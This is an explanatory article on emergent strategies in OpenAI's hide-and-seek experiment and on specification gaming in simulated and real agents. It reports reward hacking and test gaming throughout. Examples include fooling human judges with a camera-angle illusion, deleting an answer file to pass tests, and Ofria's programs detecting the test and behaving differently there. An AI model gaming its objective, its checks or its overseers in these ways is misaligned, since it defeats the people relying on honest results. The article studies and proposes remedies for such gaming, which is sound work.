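If the seekers see at least one hider in 24 of the 144 scored steps, each hider gains 120 points for the other steps and loses 24, for a total of 96, while each seeker loses 96. Because the whole team shares the reward, a well-hidden agent still loses points when a teammate is visible. The only other part of the reward is a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area.

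The agents started by moving at random and improved through reinforcement learning in self-play. According to Benson's 2019 report for *Inverse*, about 4,000 games ran in parallel and the experiment took five days.

### Six strategies

The numbers of games come from OpenAI's published account and, for the last row, from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared |
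|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | both | early in training |
| Building shelters from boxes and walls | hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with ramps | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps out of the way | hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking the boxes | hiders | 458 million |

Each strategy worked until the other team learned to counter it. Once the seekers had learned to chase, the hiders could no longer rely on running away, so they learned to block the doorways during the preparation phase, often working together. The closed shelter kept out any seeker that stayed on the floor, but it had no roof, and the seekers learned to push a ramp against the wall, climb it and jump in.

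The hiders then used part of their preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, or to take them inside the shelter. Locking a ramp stops the seekers from moving it, but they can still climb it. After another 270 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking the boxes before the seekers could move.

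The agents needed a very large batch of experience in each policy update to reach the later strategies. OpenAI reports that with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples, they never learned to lock the ramps within the number of games allowed. Above 32,000, larger batches shortened the training time but hardly changed the number of games needed. The agents could also stop at an earlier strategy when Baker and colleagues made the games less varied, for example by fixing the size of the teams.

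### How an opponent creates the next task

Baker and colleagues call this sequence an autocurriculum, a term from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). That paper, from DeepMind, describes the "problem problem" that an agent can learn only as much as its tasks require, and people have to build those tasks one at a time. Its example is a one-player version of Go in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes the game complex enough to have occupied people for millennia.

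An opponent has this effect because it changes how useful a skill is. The table gives invented figures for the share of scored steps in which the seekers see a hider.

| Hiders' strategy | Seekers can only chase | Seekers can also use ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Running away | 60% | 60% |
| Building shelters | 5% | 50% |

While the hiders only run, learning to use a ramp doesn't raise the seekers' score, so training doesn't reinforce it. Once the hiders build shelters, the same skill raises a seeker's score from about −130 to 0 per game. A seeker that happens to push a ramp against a shelter and get over the wall now receives a large reward, and the algorithm makes those actions more likely.

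But competition does not guarantee progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same few strategies forever. Leibo and colleagues warn that self-play can also cycle if a policy loses the ability to beat earlier opponents. They say successful systems usually train against a wide range of older policies as well as the newest one.

Hide-and-seek went through six stages without such cycles, but its progress also ended. Once the ramps and boxes are locked, a seeker has no tools left. An opponent can change which strategies are worth learning, but it can't add to what the arena allows, so someone still has to build a richer arena.

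### Expected strategies, surprises and flaws

Quanta Magazine reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the team, who suspected after the fourth that the agents had nothing more to discover. The agents' later behaviour has several explanations.

| Behaviour | Did the team expect it? | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters, ramps, locking ramps | yes | the rules and objects as designed |
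| Locking the boxes | no | the rules and objects as designed |
| Running away for ever behind a wall or box | no | an arena without a boundary |
| Riding on boxes | no | a fault in how agents move |
| Pushing ramps out through the walls | no | a fault in the contact physics |
| Launching upwards off a ramp | no | a fault in the contact physics |

The endless running came from an early version of the arena. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour in machine learning, report that the floor originally had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall during their head start and ran backwards with it, which kept them out of sight indefinitely. This was specification gaming, though it broke no simulated law of physics, because the hiders stayed hidden without playing the game the designers intended. The designers enclosed the arena and added the penalty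 for leaving it. Accounts differ on how common the trick was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won with it, but according to OpenAI's captions, which Packt Hub reproduces, hiders learned it only in rare cases when there was no penalty.

Riding on boxes depends on a simulator exploit. Climbing a locked ramp and stepping onto a box is fair, but moving the box from on top of it is not. A person standing on a crate can push only against the crate, so the two forces cancel, as they should have done in Sims's self-striking jumpers. In the simulation, the force on an agent comes from nowhere and acts whether or not the agent is touching the floor. When the agent grabs the box under it, this force moves both:

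$$(m_{\text{agent}} + m_{\text{box}})\,a = F - F_{\text{friction}}$$

where $a$ is their shared acceleration, $F$ the agent's driving force and $F_{\text{friction}}$ the friction between the box and the floor. The simulator could have prevented this by applying $F$ only to agents standing on the floor. The team instead left box riding in and counted it among the six strategies. "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Bowen Baker told Benson.

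The hiders also found an exploit. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. Locking a ramp also keeps seekers from using it, so both actions earn the same reward. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could throw them into the air. Dharna and colleagues note that the designers had wanted strategies a person might try, without exploiting the physics engine.

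The fifth strategy relied on a fault in the simulator, and the sixth was a response to the fifth. Without the fault, this arena might have produced only four strategies, all of which the team expected.

### Did the agents learn general skills?

Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity, another way to make agents learn without rewarding particular skills. For curiosity, they used count-based exploration, which counts how often an agent has been in each situation and rewards it for reaching rare ones. Agents learned to move boxes to new places when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but they interacted with objects much less meaningfully when it covered everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe. They built nothing like a shelter in either case. This supports the view that competition directs learning towards behaviour that people recognise as useful, though the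 evidence comes largely from watching the agents.

To get a measurable comparison, the team trained agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. Some had already been trained on hide-and-seek, some had already been trained by curiosity, and some started from scratch, with three training runs for each group.

| New task | Result of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Count objects that have moved out of sight | slightly worse than curiosity |
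| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock several boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both |
| Move boxes onto marked places | slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | same final score as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

The agents had built shelters in millions of games, but the last row shows that this gave them no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder. OpenAI attributes this to "entangled" skills, meaning that the network had learned to build shelters as part of playing hide-and-seek and could not easily separate the two. Baker and colleagues suspect that the three improvements came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the world, and that the other two tasks would have required reusing the skills themselves.

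Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer tests suggest that the agents had mostly adapted to a niche. Another outside researcher, Wojciech Jaśkowski, doubted that the study added much after similar successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. His criticism applies to the training method, which was standard, but the physical objects and the tests of transfer were more distinctive.

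### What "emergent" means in a designed arena

The designers supplied ramps that fitted the walls, boxes that could close a doorway, a way of locking both, and time to prepare, so it is fair to ask what the agents worked out for themselves. OpenAI argues that the uses they found for the objects came from the competition, because nobody rewarded them for touching objects. The evidence supports this modest claim. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, went further when he told Quanta Magazine that the agents had learned to make their own tools. They did assemble shelters, but they were given the ramps ready-made.

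Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, propose a stricter test with three conditions:

1. A designer has built the system by specifying simple, local interactions.
2. An observer who knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in different terms.
3. The link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Hide-and-seek meets the first two conditions because its design consists of forces, grabbing, locking and a reward for visibility, while observers describe shelters and tools. Shelters and ramps seem to fail the third condition because the team expected them, while box riding passes because nobody had noticed a fault in the simulator. The test's result can also change over time. Ronald and colleagues say that simulated flocking counted as emergent in 1987 but arguably no longer does, because the technique has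 become familiar. By the same reasoning, box riding stopped being emergent once someone explained the force that drives it.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) draw a more useful distinction between two kinds of surprise. In "unsurprising surprise", engineers expect a method to produce something that works but cannot fully explain how it works. Shelters and ramps fit this description. Box riding fits "surprising surprise", which takes the observer completely aback. Ronald and Sipper conclude that products built with emergent methods need especially rigorous testing, because engineers have no theory for predicting where such a product will stop working.

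### Multi-agent simulation in 2025 and 2026

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model that already had general knowledge of objects and tools. One hider prepares the arena, and then one seeker takes its turn. The agents see only first-person images, which a neural network generates from the simulated scene, and they act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they review what went wrong and write down lessons for the next round.

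Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round, within about 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth, within about 50. The 2019 agents had needed 25 million and 100 million games. The study's summary presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency, but the researchers caution in the text that the comparison is not direct. The 2019 agents had to discover that a ramp could get them over a wall, while the new ones already knew this and had to learn how to do it from what they saw.

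Other groups have used competition to teach movement itself. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to play tag, with sparse rewards and no human movements to copy. The humanoids learned to dodge, sprint and tackle.

The 2019 agents were only ever run in simulation, but some later agents trained through competition have been transferred to real robots. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to race each other and rewarded them for winning, whereas Swift was rewarded for progress towards the next gate. The competing drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block. Their policies also transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a progress reward, although both used the same simulator,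 randomisation and hardware.

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained drones with a limited field of view to chase and evade each other. They matched the simulator to the real motors so that the policies could transfer to real drones without further training. They also tested Leibo's point about older opponents. With equal amounts of training, drones that learned only against the current version of their opponent had the best average results in both roles, ahead of two methods that also used past versions. Older opponents may matter less in a game where players do not keep returning to earlier strategies.

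Teams of robots are harder to transfer from simulation to the real world than single robots, because the simulator must also predict how the robots affect one another. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) describes earlier team self-play as mostly confined to virtual worlds. It presents a training method meant to reduce these prediction errors, and a game between several teams of real robots to test the method.

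## How agents cheat in simulation, and what is done about it

Collections of behaviour that surprised the agents' designers include box riding in hide-and-seek and Karl Sims's falling and twitching creatures. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers had sent in. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gathers about 60 cases, from both learning and evolved agents, drawn from older lists and new contributions.

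### Why the collections give no rate

We can't work out how often agents cheat from these collections, because nobody recorded the number of runs in which cheating could have happened. Sixty cases might come from a thousand training runs or from a hundred million.

The collected examples are also unrepresentative. Lehman's team call their collection "greatest hits", people are more likely to send in an amusing failure than a dull one, and exploits that nobody noticed are missing. The collections also overlap. At least 14 of the roughly 60 entries in a later copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, are credited to Lehman's team. A single entry in that copy, for hide-and-seek, covers four different behaviours.

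Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in their field is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is a guess based on experience. To measure how often agents cheat, researchers would have to choose the tasks and define cheating in advance, then inspect every run or a random sample. The collections are still good evidence that cheating occurs in many kinds of system, and they show how it works.

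### Wrong objective or wrong physics

Most of the cases fall into two groups, depending on whether the behaviour would still score well if the simulated physics were perfect. If it would, the designers misspecified the objective; otherwise, the behaviour is a simulator exploit. The table applies this test to six entries from *Specification Gaming Examples*.

| Intended task | What the agent did | Would it score well with perfect physics? |
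|---|---|---|
| Keep a pancake off the ground | Threw it as high as possible | Yes |
| Carry a ball on a four-legged robot's back | Dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled along | Probably |
| Slide a block to a place on a table | Moved the table | Only if the real table can move |
| Stick to a ceiling | Used a physics bug to snap out of bounds | No |
| Run forward fast | Spun until a number overflowed | No |
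| Stack two blocks so that one touches a wall sensor | Pressed a block against the sensor in a way that left it switched on | No |

Some surprising solutions do the task in a way the researchers thought they had ruled out. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled, to see how the arm would move a box without grasping it. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open, and the arm then held the box firmly.

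### Objectives that left something out

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

Krcah then measured how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times as well as before. They had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

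The table uses invented figures for the tower and the pole to show why each measure failed. The last column gives the measure Sims had used, the height of whichever part is lowest at the time.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest position of the part that started lowest | Highest position of the lowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Rigid tower, 1 m tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
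| Pole with a heavy head, 1 m tall | 90 cm | 70 cm | close to 0 cm |

The third measure prevents the pole from scoring well because the pole's head is its lowest part by the time its foot is in the air. The measure may still have a loophole of its own.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar gap in a task where a simulated arm had to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's underside, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. If the bricks are equally tall, flipping raises the underside to the same height as stacking. A better objective would also require the red brick to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one.

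Rewards for partial progress cause trouble of another kind. In a 1998 experiment on the list, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The rider learned to circle the goal. Let $d_t$ be the distance to the goal at step $t$. If the reward is the full change in distance, as it was for the racing drone Swift between gates, the sum over a trial is

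$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T$$

A rider that returns to its starting point has $d_T = d_0$ and receives no net reward. Without the negative terms in the formula, it would gain reward on every lap. If its distance from the goal rises from 10 to 14 metres and falls back once per lap, it would gain 4 points each time.

Designers can avoid writing a reward formula by asking people to judge the results and training a network to predict their judgements. The agent can then exploit mistakes in the judgements instead of flaws in a formula. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand had to grasp a ball while people watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle, so the judges approved.

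### Errors in the simulated physics

Nick Cheney's team evolved soft robots that exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator set its time step according to the number of cells in a robot's body, with larger steps for smaller bodies. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them the largest steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the floor between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back out, which gave the robots energy to vibrate across the ground.

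If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, a cell that has sunk to depth $d$ gains

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} k d^2, \qquad d \le v h$$

where $v$ is its downward speed and $h$ the time step. On a real springy floor, the cell would lose the same energy on the way in. In the simulation it is suddenly below the surface without having pushed against anything. A step ten times as long lets it sink ten times as deep and gain up to 100 times as much energy.

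In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but evolution produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved software created forces too large for the computer to store, which rolled over to zero. In a counter that runs from 0 to 65,535, for example, a force of 65,536 becomes 0. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, although the same commands would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

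Navigation agents have exploited collisions with walls. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues in which policies slid along walls to take shortcuts through space that a robot cannot cross. If a simulator turns a slanting collision into movement along the wall, a policy can steer into the wall and still make progress, while a real robot would scrape or stop.

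### Rewards written by language models

Engineers usually need many attempts to write a good reward, and some now leave the writing to a language model. *Eureka* (2023) describes a loop with three steps:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each reward, and a separate fitness function scores the policies.
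3. The model receives the best reward and a summary of its training, and writes improved versions.

According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But people still have to supply the fitness function, and if it has a loophole like Krcah's, the loop will favour rewards that lead policies to exploit it.

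The loop also scores policies only in simulation. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors, so the search tends to favour rewards without penalties for this. They therefore told the language model, GPT-4, to include reward terms for safety and smooth movement. After training a first policy, they varied one physical parameter at a time to find the range in which the policy still worked. GPT-4 then chose 16 sets of randomisation ranges within these limits.

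The team tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk down a five-metre track at 2 m/s.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | chosen by people | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | none | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | none | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, without the tested limits | 0.09 |
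| GPT-4, with safety instruction | the full tested limits | 1.43 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, within the tested limits: average of 16 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4, within the tested limits: best of 16 | 1.83 |

The second and third rows are the most informative about cheating. Neither policy was trained with randomisation, so the difference between standing still and walking at 1.21 m/s came from the reward. An incomplete reward had apparently led the policy to learn movements that the simulator modelled badly.

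The average of 1.66 m/s is a fairer figure than the best result, because the team identified the best version only by testing all 16 on the robot. That average is 26% faster than the policy designed by people, though that policy was trained to follow many different speeds. In a second task, a robot hand had to turn a cube for 20 seconds. The average GPT-4 version turned the cube further than the human design but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human design never dropped it.

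Researchers are still looking for ways to check rewards derived from language before using them. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists verification as a remaining challenge for these rewards, and *RHyVE* (2026) treats each reward from a language model as a hypothesis to verify.

### Policies trained in learned simulators

The simulators described so far compute motion from equations that people wrote. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions, and generates the images that should follow. A second network judges whether the task succeeded. Such a simulator can imitate towels and liquids, which are hard for physics engines, but a policy can exploit its mistakes too. In a 2018 case on Krakovna's list, an agent practised dodging fireballs in a learned copy of a video game. It found a way of moving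 that, in some trials, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all.

For robot arms, the typical mistake is a false success. For example, the gripper misses a cup, but the generated video shows the cup rising with it. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why hallucinations get worse during training. The network builds each stretch of video on its own earlier output, so small errors grow. And as the policy changes, it tries actions that are rare in the recordings.

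Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) add in *PlayWorld* that the recordings mostly show people completing a task, so the network sees few failures. They let a robot arm play with objects for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. One model suggested small tasks based on what was on the table, and another tried to carry them out, often badly. The team then compared a simulator learned from six hours of play with one learned from six hours of human demonstrations. For successful runs, their image errors were almost the same, 0.082 and 0.084 on a standard scale. For missed grasps, the error was 0.066 with play and 0.080 with demonstrations. After further training in a simulator learned from play, policies succeeded up to 65% more often on the real robot.

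Jiang and colleagues limit the problem in three ways. They give the network the first image of each trial as a fixed reference to keep the scene from drifting. They start many simulated trials shortly before a difficult moment, so errors have less time to build up. Once the policy has improved, they record it in the original environment and retrain the simulator on the new data. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, for policies that began by imitating one demonstration. Each method of further training used 2,500 recorded trials per group of tasks.

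| Further training | Average of four task groups | Long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| In an earlier learned simulator | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| In WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The earlier learned simulator did not improve performance on long tasks, where errors have the most time to grow. LIBERO is itself a physics simulation, so these figures measure transfer from one simulator to another. Jiang's team also report improvements on several real robots.

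Two papers from autumn 2026 continue this work. *WoVR+* extends the method to longer tasks and several cameras. *HaWMPO* trains a network to estimate how much each generated run is hallucinated, and reduces the reward for the worst segments so the policy learns less from them.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures how much false successes flatter a policy. Its researchers replayed 240 recorded action sequences from four policies in two learned simulators, and compared the outcomes with those in a physics simulator. For the standard model, the fitted line was

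$$y = 0.919x + 0.087$$

where $x$ is a policy's success rate in the physics simulator and $y$ its rate in the learned one. A policy that always fails would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would be rated almost correctly, at 91.4%. The false successes therefore help the worst policies most. The improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed nearly all of this bias.

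This test used fixed recordings, however, whereas a policy in training keeps shifting towards behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. A learned simulator can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still have contacts, rewards or rules for ending a trial that a policy can exploit. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing learned simulators under heavy optimisation to check for such flaws.

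### Does a real robot expose the cheating?

Simulator exploits seem less worrying than misspecified objectives. A robot that depends on free energy from a simulated floor should fail in its first real trial, because a real floor provides none. Flipping a brick, by contrast, works just as well on a real table, so the transfer would look like a success.

Physical robots also exploit loopholes in their objectives. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. In another entry, a Lego robot was rewarded for staying on a track and had no command for reversing. It learned to back up along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, which kept it away from the curve ahead. Neither entry describes a policy transferred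 from a simulator, and the first comes from a social media post, but both show that a robot can exploit a loophole without any error in simulated physics.

Behaviour learned from a misspecified objective doesn't always transfer intact, though. The illusion that the hand was holding a ball depended on the position of one camera. The Go1 trained without safety terms in its reward learned movements that failed on hardware, so it could not walk at all.

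Failure on a real robot shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Chua and colleagues ran a navigation policy on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which had to find objects on a university floor. It succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, compared with 53.9% in simulation. In two trials an operator had to stop the robot from walking into glass, and in five it entered areas that were off limits. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to these and other differences between the building and the simulation, and they found no cheating. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the real-world success rate runs from about 34% to 57%, which includes the simulation result, so chance alone could explain the difference. An engineer who saw only the two success rates could not tell whether the policy had exploited the simulator, the building differed from the simulation,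 or the gap was due to chance.

A successful transfer also does not prove that a policy is free of exploits. Yin and colleagues found that several policies had partly learned to exploit a learned simulator, using actions that made no sense in reality, yet these policies often worked well on the real robot. They suspect that the policies had also learned useful movements, and that the situations that triggered the senseless actions never arose in reality. Other policies kept improving in the simulator with longer training while their success rate on the real robot fell. The team give no counts for either observation.

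Krakovna and colleagues make the broader objection that a simulator bug is only one kind of wrong assumption, and that designers also make wrong assumptions about the real world. Their example is a system for directing traffic whose designers never considered that the road network's software might have security holes. In a real case from 2002, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit worked in reality, but only while those computers were running.

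Real trials are therefore good at catching exploits that the whole behaviour depends on. They are poor at revealing flaws in the objective, because a robot that exploits a loophole in the objective can score as highly in reality as in simulation.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to watch what the agent does. Krcah found his falling poles this way, and Feldt became suspicious because good scores came too early. But nobody can watch thousands of candidates, and the observer has to know what to look for. Lehman and colleagues recount an attempt to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. The experimenters were delighted with the evolved solutions' high scores until a specialist saw that the solutions described chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept.

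Once researchers find an exploit, they can patch the simulator's physics. Cheney's team increased the damping where robots touched the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. But a patch fixes only the errors someone has noticed. When William Punch used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best solution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists he was working with corrected their model, then ended the collaboration when the next run produced a solution that broke a different physical law.

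Randomisation can remove exploits before anyone has found them, provided they depend on something that is randomised. In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated the two, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and ate every other one. Presenting them in random order solved the problem. Varying friction and mass works the same way against exploits that need one exact value. Randomisation does not fix loopholes in the reward or errors present in every simulated world, such as an integration method that always adds energy.

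Running the finished policy in a second simulator can catch errors peculiar to the first, and Liao's team did this before running their policy on the real humanoid. The check fails if both simulators share the error, for example because both use the same incorrect description of the robot or treat its soft parts as rigid. It also cannot reveal a misspecified objective if both simulators use the same score, because a flipped brick gets the full score in both.

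That leaves auditing the test for success by looking for ways to pass it without doing the task. People easily miss these, as they did with GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution. Its users tested a sorting program by checking that the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list. Another test compared the output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and every candidate then received a perfect score. Requiring the output to contain all the original numbers and protecting the answer file would have prevented both failures.

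Networks that judge success also need scrutiny. A team trained one on images of completed and uncompleted tasks, then used it to reward a robot for pushing an object onto a marker. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that the network rated as certain success, although the object was not on the marker. The training images included no such failures. Adding them would correct this mistake, but with further training the robot could find another one to exploit.

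A test can also stop working because agents adapt to it. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that were faster than their parents. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

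Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. If a program performs such a task with probability $p$, its chance of skipping it in the test and performing it afterwards is

$$p(1-p)$$

which is greatest at $p = 0.5$, where one in four gets both. Ofria finally stopped relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates in the main population and removed any program there that would have outpaced its ancestors.
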